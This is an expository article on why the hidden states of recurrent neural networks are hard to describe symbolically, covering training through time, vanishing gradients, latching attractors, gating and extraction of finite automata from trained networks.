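# Why the internal states of recurrent networks are hard to describe in symbols, and what training through time means for inspecting them

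## Recurrent networks, their hidden state, and what counts as a symbolic description

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. This vector, called the hidden state, is the only connection between steps, so if the first word of a sentence affects the network's output at the tenth word, the effect passes through the hidden state.

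Recurrent networks were for years a standard tool for speech recognition and machine translation. Transformers, which compare the positions in a text with one another instead of carrying a state, have since taken over most of that work, but their computation grows with the square of the text's length. Recurrence has returned in newer designs such as Mamba because their computation grows only in proportion to length, as Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) note in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*.

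The hidden state of a trained recurrent network is a list of perhaps several hundred unlabelled real numbers that change at each time step. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to replace those numbers with something a person can read and check, such as a table or a short program. How far this can succeed depends on what the hidden state is, and researchers disagree about that.

### The update

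The usual task is prediction. The network receives the elements of a sequence in order, and after each one it outputs a probability for every possible next element. Two equations cover it:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state after that input, and $y_t$ is the output. The state usually starts at zero. The functions $f$ and $g$ stay the same at every step. If the latest letter was "q", a good $y_t$ puts most of its probability on "u". The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of the elements that occurred, and training increases this product on real data.

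The simplest choice of $f$, which Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, use as their baseline, is in essence

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $W$ and $U$ are matrices of weights and $b$ is a vector of constants. Each entry of the new state (each "unit") is a weighted sum of the input and of the old state's entries, which tanh then squeezes into the range from −1 to 1. Some networks use ReLU in place of tanh: it turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Either way, the network overwrites its whole state at every step, so a number lasts only if the weights recompute it each time.

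The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has a way to leave numbers alone:

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$
$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}))$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The vector $\tilde{h}_t$ is a candidate for the new state. The update gate $z_t$ sets how much of the candidate to mix with the old state, like the valve that blends hot and cold water, in the comparison that *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) uses. With the gate at 0 an entry stays exactly as it was. With the gate at 0.01 for a hundred steps, about 37 percent of the original value is left. The reset gate $r_t$ acts earlier, on the candidate: when it is near 0, the network computes the candidate as if the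 current input were the first in the sequence. (Textbooks differ on the direction of the update gate. In *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) a high value keeps the old state.)

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is older than the GRU, and its hidden state includes a second vector, the memory cell. One gate controls how much of the old cell to keep, another how much new content to add, and a third how much of the cell reaches the rest of the network. A GRU exposes its whole hidden state to the rest of the network.

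Gates can improve a recurrent network's performance a good deal. Chung and colleagues trained tanh, GRU and LSTM networks with about the same number of weights on music and on raw speech. The three performed similarly on the music. On one of the speech sets, the average negative log-probability on test data (lower is better) was 6.44 for the tanh network, which has no gates, 3.59 for the GRU and 2.70 for the LSTM.

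Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025) argue in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* that hidden units take part in the computation as well as storing information. An input can add to the state, but it can also flip or rotate what is already there. A description that only lists stored items would therefore leave out what the network does to them.

### Unrolling the network into layers

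Writing the update out for three steps gives

$$h_3 = f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3)$$

which is a chain of three functions, each feeding the next. An ordinary deep network has the same shape. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, define one as a sequence of functions, one per layer, with each layer's output serving as the next layer's input. So a recurrent network that runs for $T$ steps is a feedforward network with $T$ layers, and researchers call this rewriting "unrolling".

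Unlike an ordinary network, the unrolled network has the same weights in every layer and receives a new piece of input at each one. Its depth also depends on the length of the input, so the same weights make a 10-layer network for a 10-letter word and an 8,000-layer network for an audio clip of 8,000 samples. A procedure called backpropagation through time trains the network in this unrolled form.

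### Three forms of symbolic description

A symbolic description is a finite, discrete account of what a network does, such as a state table, a program, or a list of named variables with rules.

A state table is a written description of a finite automaton, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of inputs, a starting state, and a transition function that gives the next state for every pair of state and input. The usual small example is parity, the task of reporting after each bit of a stream whether the number of 1s so far is odd (output 1) or even (output 0). The automaton for parity has two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", switches state when it reads a 1, and stays in the same state when it reads a 0.

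A program for the same task sets a variable to 0, replaces it with 1 minus itself whenever a 1 arrives, and outputs it at every step.

Named variables with rules suit tasks with several parts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses a task with two pairs of shapes, where the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The description has one variable for whether the first pair matches, one for whether the second does, and a rule that the output is true when the two variables agree.

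The form of symbolic description hardly matters for parity, but it does for larger tasks. Twenty independent yes-or-no variables fit on a page, but the corresponding state table can need 1,048,576 states. A program that counts open brackets takes a few lines, but a state table needs another state for each further depth of nesting, so a table covering every depth would be infinite. A claim that a network has no compact symbolic description may therefore be true only of the form that was tried.

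A symbolic description can also be partial. Brenner and Koppe (2026), in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, build networks in which only a few units are nonlinear, and record at each step whether each of those units is above or below zero. Two such units divide the space of hidden states into four regions, coded 00, 01, 10 and 11, so a run of the network becomes a string of codes. This string is a symbolic trace, but it doesn't necessarily give a state table, because two vectors in the same region can move to different regions on the same input.

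### Parity as a table and as a vector

A network that receives a sequence one bit at a time needs only an internal switch that flips on each 1 to compute parity. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) points out that the task is harder when the network receives the whole sequence at once, because the number of distinct patterns grows with the length. There are about 18 billion billion strings of 64 bits.

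Grazzi and colleagues give a recurrent update that computes parity with a one-number state. The state stays the same when the input is 0 and changes from $h_{t-1}$ to $1 - h_{t-1}$ when the input is 1. The output is the state.

A plain ReLU network can also do it, with two units $u$ and $v$:

$$u_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_{t-1} - 2v_{t-1} + x_t)$$
$$v_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_{t-1} - 2v_{t-1} + x_t - 1)$$
$$y_t = u_t - 2v_t$$

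On the stream 1, 0, 1, 1 the automaton and both networks run as follows.

| Step | Input | Automaton state | One-number state | ReLU state (u, v) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | even | 0 | (0, 0) | none |
| 1 | 1 | odd | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | odd | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | even | 0 | (2, 1) | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | odd | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |

The ReLU network has two vectors for "even", (0, 0) at the start and (2, 1) after step 3. The definition that Grazzi and colleagues use for linear recurrent layers allows several vectors to share one symbol. By that definition, a network implements an automaton if some map takes each reachable hidden state to an automaton state, covers all the automaton's states, and respects the transitions. Respecting the transitions means that updating the vector and then mapping it gives the same result as mapping it first and then looking up the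 next state in the table. Here the map is $u - 2v$, with 0 meaning even and 1 meaning odd.

### What makes a description faithful

A description is faithful if it predicts what the network does, including on new inputs and after someone changes part of the hidden state. Matching the network's outputs on a test set is a much weaker standard.

New inputs alone can expose a bad description. Grazzi and colleagues mention another way to compute parity, in which the network keeps a running total of the 1s and the output function computes whether the total is odd. On short streams, this network's outputs match those of the two-state table. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Once the total reaches that number, the output stays at 0, while the table still predicts a flip with every further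 1.

The other half of the test is whether the description predicts the network's output after an intervention on its internal state. Geiger and colleagues formalize one kind, the interchange intervention, which saves part of the internal state from a run on one input and puts it into a run on a different input.

In the ReLU network above, the state after the stream 1, 1 is (2, 1). If we insert this state after step 2 of the run on 1, 0, 1, 1, the matching change in the table is from "odd" to "even". According to the table, the last two outputs should then be 1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1, and the network produces those outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the description give the same output. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for the task with the pairs of shapes, and its output matches that of its description on all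 of the more than half a million possible swaps.

A high score on this test is still not enough to show that a symbolic description is faithful, because someone has to choose the map between vectors and symbols, and a sufficiently flexible map can produce a high score whatever the network computes. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions and with no limit on the map, any network matches any algorithm perfectly. On the task of identifying a sentence's indirect object, their maps reached 100 percent interchange accuracy even on untrained language models with random weights. This seems to mean that a match is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the map is restricted. The map for the parity network is one subtraction, so its match is informative. If translating (2, 1) into "even" had required a large neural network, the match would have been weak evidence.

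A state table also leaves out small errors in the state vector. If the one-number parity network starts at 0.1 instead of 0, its states on the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. Rounding still gives the right answers, but the error of 0.1 never shrinks, and further small errors can add to it. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) proved a general result for updates that are affine in the state, meaning a matrix times the old state plus a constant, where both may depend on the input. If such an update preserves every symbolic state exactly, it cannot correct errors along the directions that separate those states. A tanh network can correct them because its response to an error depends on the current state. A state table has no entry for "even, but off by 0.1", so two networks with the same table can differ in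 how long they keep following it.

### How concepts are located in an image classifier

Most methods for finding concepts inside networks were developed for feedforward classifiers, which map one fixed input to a label in a single pass. In an image classifier, researchers can work out what a unit represents by finding the images that activate it most and seeing what they have in common.

In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualized what the filters of an image network respond to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that they found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in deeper ones. Feature visualization, in the form that Olah and colleagues popularized in 2017, generates an artificial image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced the same year, uses photographs in which people have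 outlined and labelled objects such as lamps and trees, and checks which outlines best match the area where a unit is active. All these methods tie a unit, or a direction in the space of activations, to a pattern in the present input.

Later work made researchers more careful. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, review findings that a unit's selectivity for a concept is a poor guide to its importance for the task, that compelling visualizations can be only weakly connected to the computation, and that information a researcher can decode from a network may play no part in its output. Many units also respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers shifted from studying single units to studying directions. Barez and colleagues therefore require that a feature's activity predict the concept and that changing the feature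 change the related behaviour.

Recurrence disrupts this approach in three ways. The hidden state depends on the whole history of inputs, so the same input can lead to different results. The network uses the same weights at every step, whatever it is processing. And a number in the hidden state may affect the output only many steps later.

Researchers hold four views of what the hidden state is. The first is that a trained network contains a finite automaton whose states are clusters of similar vectors. The second treats the state as a point moving through a continuous space, and describes where it settles and the paths it takes. The third treats the state as a belief about the future, updated with each input, consisting of the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden conditions of whatever produces the sequence. The fourth looks for concepts as directions in the state,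 much as in image classifiers. These views can overlap, and they nearly coincide for a network as small as the one in the parity example. They differ on whether training produces separate states or graded ones, whether a state's meaning lies in the inputs that led to it or in the later outputs it helps produce, and which kind of description still predicts the network's behavior after an intervention. The answers also bear on whether recurrent networks are really harder to explain than feedforward ones.

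## How training sends error back through time

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. In next-element prediction, the loss at one step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the element that came next, and the total loss is the sum over all steps. The gradient is the list of rates at which the total loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent computes the gradient, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

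A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, and a weight's effect at step 3 may first matter for the loss at step 40. Backpropagation through time computes these delayed effects. It strongly influences what the hidden state comes to store, because training adjusts the weights to keep an early input only if the benefit of keeping it shows up in the gradient.

### The chain rule over many steps

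Take a state of one number. If a small change in $h_1$ changes $h_2$ by half as much, and a small change in $h_2$ changes $h_3$ by half as much, then a small change in $h_1$ changes $h_3$ by a quarter as much. That is the chain rule. When the state has several numbers, a matrix takes the place of each factor. This matrix, the state Jacobian, has one entry for every pair of units: the rate at which one unit of the new state changes with one unit of the old state. Over a longer stretch the matrices multiply:

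$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t'}} = J_t\, J_{t-1} \cdots J_{t'+1}, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}$$

In the plain tanh network, $J_i$ is the recurrent matrix $U$ with each row multiplied by the slope of tanh at that unit, $1 - h_i^2$. A unit with a value close to −1 or 1 has a slope close to 0, so it passes back almost none of the error it receives.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the gradient of the loss at step $t$ as a sum over all the earlier steps at which the weights $\theta$ acted:

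$$\frac{d L_t}{d\theta} = \sum_{k \le t} \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial h_t}\, \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k}\, \frac{\partial^{+} h_k}{\partial \theta}$$

The last factor is the direct effect of the weights on the state at step $k$, with the state before it held constant. The middle factor is the product of Jacobians, which carries the error from step $t$ back to step $k$. Each term is therefore the part of the gradient of the loss at step $t$ that comes from using the weights at step $k$. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the same calculation as running ordinary backpropagation through the $T$ layers of the unrolled network, then adding up the gradients of the shared weights over time.

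Nobody computes each of these products separately. The backward pass starts at the last step and works towards the first, keeping one vector $\delta_t$, the gradient of the total loss with respect to the state $h_t$:

$$\delta_t = \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial h_t} + J_{t+1}^{\top}\, \delta_{t+1}$$

The first term, the immediate part, comes from the loss at this step. The second, the future part, comes from all later losses through the next state. Hochreiter gives the same rule for individual units in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*.

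The immediate part and the part passed back from later steps can have opposite signs. Suppose a small change in a one-number state halves at each step, and the immediate parts at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0.2, 0 and −0.8. The total at step 3, the last step, is −0.8. At step 2 it is 0 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.4, and at step 1 it is 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0. Raising $h_1$ a little would increase the loss at step 1 and reduce the loss at step 3 by the same amount. Training therefore doesn't push $h_1$ in either direction, although the loss at step 1 alone would push it down.

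### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Backpropagation over 50 steps multiplies the error gradient by 50 Jacobians. If each one scales the gradient by 0.9, the result is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, of its original size. If each one scales it by 1.1, the result is about 117 times its original size. The first case is called a vanishing gradient and the second an exploding gradient. Because Jacobians are matrices, their product can shrink the gradient in one direction and stretch it in another, so both can happen in the same network.

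Deep feedforward networks have this problem too, but their layers have different weights, so large and small factors can partly offset one another. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the decay or growth can be much more systematic and severe in a recurrent network because the same matrix $U$ enters every factor.

Pascanu and colleagues showed that in a tanh network the far contributions must vanish if $U$ shortens every vector by at least some fixed fraction, because the slope of tanh is never above 1. Sigmoid units have slopes of at most a quarter, so there the far contributions vanish even if $U$ lengthens vectors almost fourfold. Contributions can explode only if $U$ exceeds these limits, and even then they may not. Hochreiter points out that larger weights don't prevent vanishing, since they drive sigmoid units towards their extremes, where the slopes are close to 0. A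 larger learning rate doesn't help either, because it enlarges the near and far contributions alike.

Usually only part of the gradient vanishes. El Hihi and Bengio note in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies* that the terms with a short distance between $k$ and $t$ dominate the sum. Training therefore keeps improving the network's use of recent inputs, and the loss may fall for a long time while the network learns nothing about distant ones.

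Hochreiter's 1998 article describes networks trained on two sequences that differed only in their first and last symbols. Each sequence began and ended with the same symbol, so the network had to remember the first to predict the last. With a gap of 4 steps between them, an exact gradient method called real-time recurrent learning succeeded in 22 to 78 percent of trials, depending on the learning rate. With a gap of 10 steps, it never succeeded. With a gap of 100, backpropagation through time failed in every trial, even after five million sequences, while an LSTM succeeded in every trial after about 5,000.

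Exploding gradients are easier to deal with. Pascanu and colleagues argue that these gradients create steep walls in the loss, where an ordinary update throws the weights far from a good region. Their remedy, gradient clipping, shortens the gradient to a fixed length whenever it exceeds a threshold. Clipping keeps the gradient's direction, so it can't restore contributions that have already vanished.

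### Truncated backpropagation

The backward pass needs the states from the whole forward run, so its memory use grows with the length of the sequence. For long texts and recordings, practitioners often truncate the backward pass by cutting the sequence into blocks of, say, 20 steps. The hidden state passes from one block to the next as usual, but the backward pass stops at the start of each block and treats the incoming state as a constant. This removes from the sum every term in which step $k$ lies in an earlier block than step $t$.

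A network trained with truncated backpropagation can still use information from earlier blocks that happens to be in its state, but error does not flow back to the steps that stored it. If an opening quotation mark falls in one block and the closing mark in the next, the loss at the closing mark does not train the network to remember the opening one. The network may still learn to do so from shorter quotations that fit inside a block, because the same weights apply at every step.

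Truncation does little harm to a network with a short memory, but it removes most of the signal from one with a long memory. If credit shrinks by a constant factor at every step, the share that comes from 20 or more steps back is that factor to the power of 20, which is 12 percent for a factor of 0.9 and 82 percent for 0.99. Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues (2019) make a related point about the trained network in *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients*. If the network's update always brings states closer together, a feedforward network that receives only a window of recent inputs can replace it with arbitrarily small error.

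### Why a secure memory is hard to train

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, showed that for one important kind of memory, better starting weights do not preserve the contributions from distant time steps. They wanted a network to store information for any length of time, to resist noise, including any input irrelevant to the answer, and to be trainable in reasonable time. They call storing a definite bit in this durable way latching.

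Their smallest example is a single neuron that feeds back into itself:

$$a_t = w \tanh(a_{t-1}) + \text{input}_t$$

With $w = 1.25$ and no input, the state settles at 0.888 or −0.888, where $a = 1.25 \tanh(a)$. Zero also solves the equation, but the slope there is 1.25, so any small deviation grows. The two nonzero solutions are attractors, and the sign of the state stores one bit.

The slope of the update at 0.888 is $1.25\,(1 - \tanh^2(0.888))$, or 0.619, so a small disturbance shrinks to 62 percent of its size at every step. This is why noise doesn't erase the bit. Training multiplies the error signal by the same slope at each step back in time, so after 20 steps only $0.619^{20}$ of it, or about 0.00007, is left.

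Bengio and colleagues also note that for every $w$ above 1, inputs smaller than a critical size can never flip the sign, however long they last. This critical size rises with $w$. The values in the table follow from the equation.

| Weight w | Positive attractor | Critical input | Slope at attractor | Gradient left after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none (only 0) | no bit to protect | 0.9 | 0.12 |
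| 1.05 | 0.389 | 0.007 | 0.906 | 0.14 |
| 1.25 | 0.888 | 0.078 | 0.619 | 0.00007 |
| 2 | 1.915 | 0.533 | 0.166 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Raising $w$ from 1.05 to 2 makes the memory about 70 times more tolerant of noise, but the gradient almost disappears. The row for $w = 0.9$ illustrates a distinction that Ribeiro and colleagues draw: the gradient vanishes there too, but the neuron returns to 0 from any starting value and stores nothing in the long run. Vanishing gradients are therefore a poor sign that a network has learned a latch, since a network that forgets has them too.

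The same argument applies more generally to a network that stores a bit by staying near one of several hyperbolic attractors. A hyperbolic attractor is a set of states that the update maps onto itself and at which every eigenvalue of the Jacobian is below 1 in absolute value. Where the Jacobian stretches changes, small noise can grow until the state drifts towards the wrong attractor. In a region where every Jacobian shrinks changes to at most a fraction $\lambda$ of their size, inputs no larger than $(1-\lambda)d$ keep the state within a distance $d$ of the path it would have taken without them. But the gradient over $k$ steps there is at most $\lambda^k$. A smaller $\lambda$ lets the network tolerate more noise but makes the gradient fade faster, so a network that stores a bit this way cannot both resist noise and be trained efficiently over long spans.

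Suppose one part of a network, A, detects an event and another part, B, has to remember it until the end of the sequence. Before B has learned to store anything, A's output hardly affects the final loss, so A gets almost no gradient. Once B latches the event securely, A's output strongly affects the loss, but the gradient fades on its way back through B. Bengio and colleagues conclude that A is very hard to train in either case.

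Their result also covers a network that jumps between attractors the way a finite automaton changes states. Gradient descent would be very unlikely to find a network that holds each state in the automaton's table as a separate attractor if it learned only from examples with long dependencies.

In their first experiments, Bengio and colleagues used gradient descent to choose the first three inputs to the single neuron so that its final output would reach 0.8 or −0.8 despite random noise in between. Training succeeded less often as the sequences got longer. These failures can't be attributed to gradients alone, because the noise had a variance of 0.2, which is enough by itself to flip the neuron at $w = 1.25$.

 

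"Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent Is Difficult" compared six training methods on three tasks, one of which was parity. Ordinary backpropagation got worse as the sequences grew. Only simulated annealing and discrete error propagation solved parity. Simulated annealing, a random search that uses no gradient, took about ten times as much training as the others. Discrete error propagation replaces the smooth units with hard thresholds and sends back a desired jump instead of a slope, so the signal doesn't fade around a loop.

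The difficulty remains even when a system is built with discrete states. Bengio and Frasconi, in *Credit Assignment through Time*, trained a system with a fixed, finite set of states and learned transition probabilities. It did much better than backpropagation, but in many cases the credit spread over all the states until no state received more than another. El Hihi and Bengio attribute this to another long product, this one of transition matrices, which loses information unless the transitions are nearly certain.

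In their 1994 result, Bengio and colleagues say only that training becomes increasingly inefficient over longer time spans, not that it becomes impossible, and they leave open the case of chaotic attractors. Pascanu and colleagues object that the analysis treats inputs as bounded noise, whereas real inputs are supposed to move the state from one attractor to another. Near the boundary between two attractors, a tiny change in the state can determine which one it ends up in, and the gradient can explode.

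### The curse of memory

A designer could try to avoid all this by keeping every factor just below 1, so that the gradient neither explodes nor fades quickly. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, found that a further problem appears, which they call the curse of memory. (The term comes from Li, E and colleagues (2020), in *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, who used it for something else: the number of units a linear network needs, and the time it takes to train, can grow exponentially with the memory in the task.)

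Consider a state of one number with the update $h_{t+1} = \lambda h_t + x_t$. Written out, the state is a fading sum of past inputs, and its derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is another sum:

$$h_t = x_{t-1} + \lambda x_{t-2} + \lambda^2 x_{t-3} + \cdots$$
$$\frac{dh_t}{d\lambda} = x_{t-2} + 2\lambda x_{t-3} + 3\lambda^2 x_{t-4} + \cdots$$

If the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1, the average square of the derivative is the sum of the squared coefficients:

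$$E\left[\left(\frac{dh_t}{d\lambda}\right)^2\right] = 1 + 4\lambda^2 + 9\lambda^4 + \cdots = \frac{1+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3}$$

This is about 264 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and about 251,000 at $\lambda = 0.99$. The square roots are about 16 and 501, so increasing $\lambda$ by 0.001 typically shifts the state by 0.016 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and by 0.5 at $\lambda = 0.99$. The state is also larger at $\lambda = 0.99$, but the shift still rises from 0.7 percent of the state's typical size to 7 percent.

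The dynamics are stable throughout because every Jacobian equals $\lambda$, which is below 1. The sensitivity arises because the same $\lambda$ acts at every step, and a state with a long memory retains the effects of more of those steps. Correlated inputs increase the sensitivity. Zucchet and Orvieto plotted the loss for a network of this kind as it learned to imitate another. They found wide flat regions, where the gradient vanishes, and a valley around the solution that became narrower as the memory got longer. A step size large enough to cross the flat regions will overshoot the valley.

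Orthogonal recurrent matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, prevent vanishing and explosion in a linear network. According to Zucchet and Orvieto, the weights can remain hard to tune even then.

### Gates, diagonal recurrences and reparametrization

The simplest way to keep a gradient from vanishing is to add each new input to the old state, so that the error is multiplied by exactly 1 at each step back. But irrelevant inputs also accumulate. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step adds up to noise with a standard deviation of 1 after 100 steps. Hochreiter describes the LSTM as a way around this, with a memory cell that keeps the error flow constant and gates that keep irrelevant inputs out. In his experiments, LSTMs learned to bridge gaps of about 1,000 steps after 49,000 training sequences, compared with 30,000 sequences for gaps of about 50 steps.

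This explanation assumes that the gates already have useful values. Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, point out that training has to find those values through the same fading gradient. For the GRU as defined earlier, the gradient at the update gate is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = \delta_t \odot (\tilde{h}_t - h_{t-1})$$

and $\delta_t$ has already passed through all the later Jacobians. Computing the gates from the current input alone doesn't solve this. If such a gate keeps half of the old state at each step, about a millionth of the signal is left after 20 steps.

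Fan and colleagues tested the idea on sequences in which only two symbols mattered. The label depended on which pair of symbols appeared and whether they were equal. When the two symbols were always at opposite ends, GRUs and LSTMs fell to about 50 percent accuracy on long sequences, which is what a network gets by recognizing the last symbol and guessing the rest. When the researchers moved both symbols into the final ten positions in 20 percent of the training sequences, their accuracy on the long-distance cases rose to roughly 90 percent or more. A plain tanh network stayed near 50 percent.

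The researchers also looked at single GRU runs on a simpler version with 100 steps. When the training data had no short examples, the largest gradient recorded at the start of the sequence was around $10^{-12}$. In a successful run with short examples, it was between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. That run's update gate learned to copy the state across irrelevant symbols and to write when a relevant one arrived. The networks were tiny, mostly with about ten units, and the researchers did not test cause and effect by intervening on the gates. Still, the results fit a remark by Bengio and colleagues that starting with short sequences quickly puts a network in the right region. Gates seem to make long memory trainable mainly when the data also contain shorter versions of the same problem.

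In a diagonal linear recurrence, each entry of the state is multiplied by its own factor and doesn't mix with the others during the update, so a designer can keep every factor below 1 directly. Zucchet and Orvieto compared a fully connected linear network with a diagonal design, the linear recurrent unit, on imitating random linear systems. The diagonal design did much better when those systems had long memories, with a tenth of the parameters. Most of the gain came from splitting the recurrent matrix into small independent blocks. The loss was about as sharply curved as in the fully connected network, but the sharp directions lined up with a few individual weights. Adam, a common training method that adapts the step size for each weight, could therefore take small steps for those weights and larger ones for the rest.

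Reparametrization means training a different number from which the network computes $\lambda$. With $\lambda = \exp(-\exp(\nu))$, for example, equal steps in $\nu$ produce smaller steps in $\lambda$ as $\lambda$ approaches 1. Zucchet and Orvieto combine this with scaling the inputs by $\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$, which they treat as a constant when taking the derivative. For uncorrelated inputs, the average squared sensitivity is then about 0.45 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 0.50 at $\lambda = 0.99$, instead of 264 and 251,000. The correction is only partial for correlated inputs. Gates have a similar effect because a sigmoid also flattens near 1. At the start of training, the gradients of a GRU stayed about the same size regardless of how long its memory was.

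*The Cost of Long Memory* (Song, 2026) lists several designs from 2025 that continue this work, including HOPE, which describes a linear recurrence in different coordinates to make long memory more robust. It also lists a study by Liu and Li of how the initial time scales control what a diagonal state remembers.

### What this predicts about the hidden state

These results suggest that long memory that gradients can train tends to be graded and near the edge of stability, though none of the papers proves this for trained networks in general. A gradient survives a long span only if some direction in the state has factors close to 1 at every step. Along such a direction, a small difference between two states also survives. For example, values that start at 0.7 and 0.8 stay apart, whereas a latch would pull both to the same value.

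Song proves part of this for networks whose updates shrink the difference between any two states to at most a fraction $\rho$ of its size. In the tasks he considers, the importance of past inputs falls off slowly, as a power of their distance. The influence of an input $j$ steps back falls at least as fast as $\rho^j$, so $\rho$ must approach 1 to make the prediction error arbitrarily small. At a distance of 1,000 steps, a power law of $j^{-1.5}$ still gives a weight of about 0.00003, while $0.9^{1000}$ is smaller than $10^{-45}$. Bringing $\rho$ close to 1 is necessary here but not sufficient. In Song's experiments, a diagonal model kept improving as $\rho$ rose towards 1, but a gated one stopped improving.

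The GRU runs of Fan and colleagues also fit this pattern. In the failed run, the recorded gradients fell by about nine orders of magnitude over 100 steps, an average factor of about 0.81 per step. In the successful run, they stayed within roughly one order of magnitude, an average factor of about 0.98 or more per step.

However, Ribeiro and colleagues found that networks can acquire new attractors during training on tasks that need long-term memory, so experiments are needed to determine whether trained states end up discrete or graded. The inference is weakest when the data include short versions of the task, because a network can learn a firm latch over ten steps and then use it over a thousand.

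## The view that a trained network contains a finite automaton

A finite automaton can track parity, add two binary numbers digit by digit, or check the form of an email address exactly, because each task needs only a small, fixed amount of memory. According to the automaton view, if a recurrent network does such a task well, its hidden state must hold the same information as the automaton's current state. Researchers should therefore be able to recover the automaton from the network and check it.

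Part of this argument is the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) uses as a starting point. A language here is a set of strings, such as all bit strings with an odd number of 1s. Two prefixes are equivalent if adding the same ending to both always gives two strings that are both in the language or both outside it. In the example, 1 and 100 are equivalent, but 1 and 11 are not. According to the theorem, a finite automaton can recognize a language exactly when the number of equivalence classes is finite, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class.

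A network that classifies every string correctly must reach different vectors after two beginnings that are not equivalent, because its later outputs depend only on the vector and the later inputs. Each vector it reaches therefore belongs to one class of equivalent beginnings, and each update of the vector matches a transition between classes. So the network implements the smallest automaton for the task, whatever its vectors look like.

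The empirical claim is that vectors of the same class cluster in the state space. If they were scattered, nobody would find the automaton by looking at them. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, plotted the vectors of a four-unit network that had learned to reject strings with three 0s in a row, and found clusters. The clusters tended to be better separated in networks that did well on unseen strings. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites some theoretical support for the clustering, a 1996 proof by Casey that a network which robustly learns such a language must organize its state space to match the automaton.

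### Dividing the state space into cells

Giles and colleagues introduced the classic extraction method in 1992, and Omlin and Giles describe it in detail. Each unit in their networks takes values between 0 and 1. The method divides this range into $q$ equal intervals, which gives $q^N$ cells for a network with $N$ units. It then runs the network from its initial vector, once on input 0 and once on input 1, and records which cells the new vectors fall in.

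Each cell reached for the first time becomes a state of the automaton, and that state is accepting if the output unit is above 0.5. The method then gives the network 0 and 1 as inputs from that state. When an input leads to a cell already visited, the method records the transition and follows that path no further. It stops when every state has a transition for every symbol. A standard algorithm then merges states that accept exactly the same continuations.

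The table is built using only the first vector to reach each cell, so if two vectors in the same cell move to different cells on the same input, it records only one of the moves. A finer grid makes this rarer but can produce many more states. Omlin and Giles suggest raising $q$ from 2 and keeping the first automaton that classifies all the training strings correctly.

They tested the rule on a randomly generated language with ten states, using networks with eight units. After training on 1,000 strings, 25 networks misclassified an average of 4.59 percent of random strings of 1,000 symbols. The automata extracted from them misclassified 0.02 percent. With 300 training strings, the networks misclassified 25.89 percent and the automata 12.39 percent.

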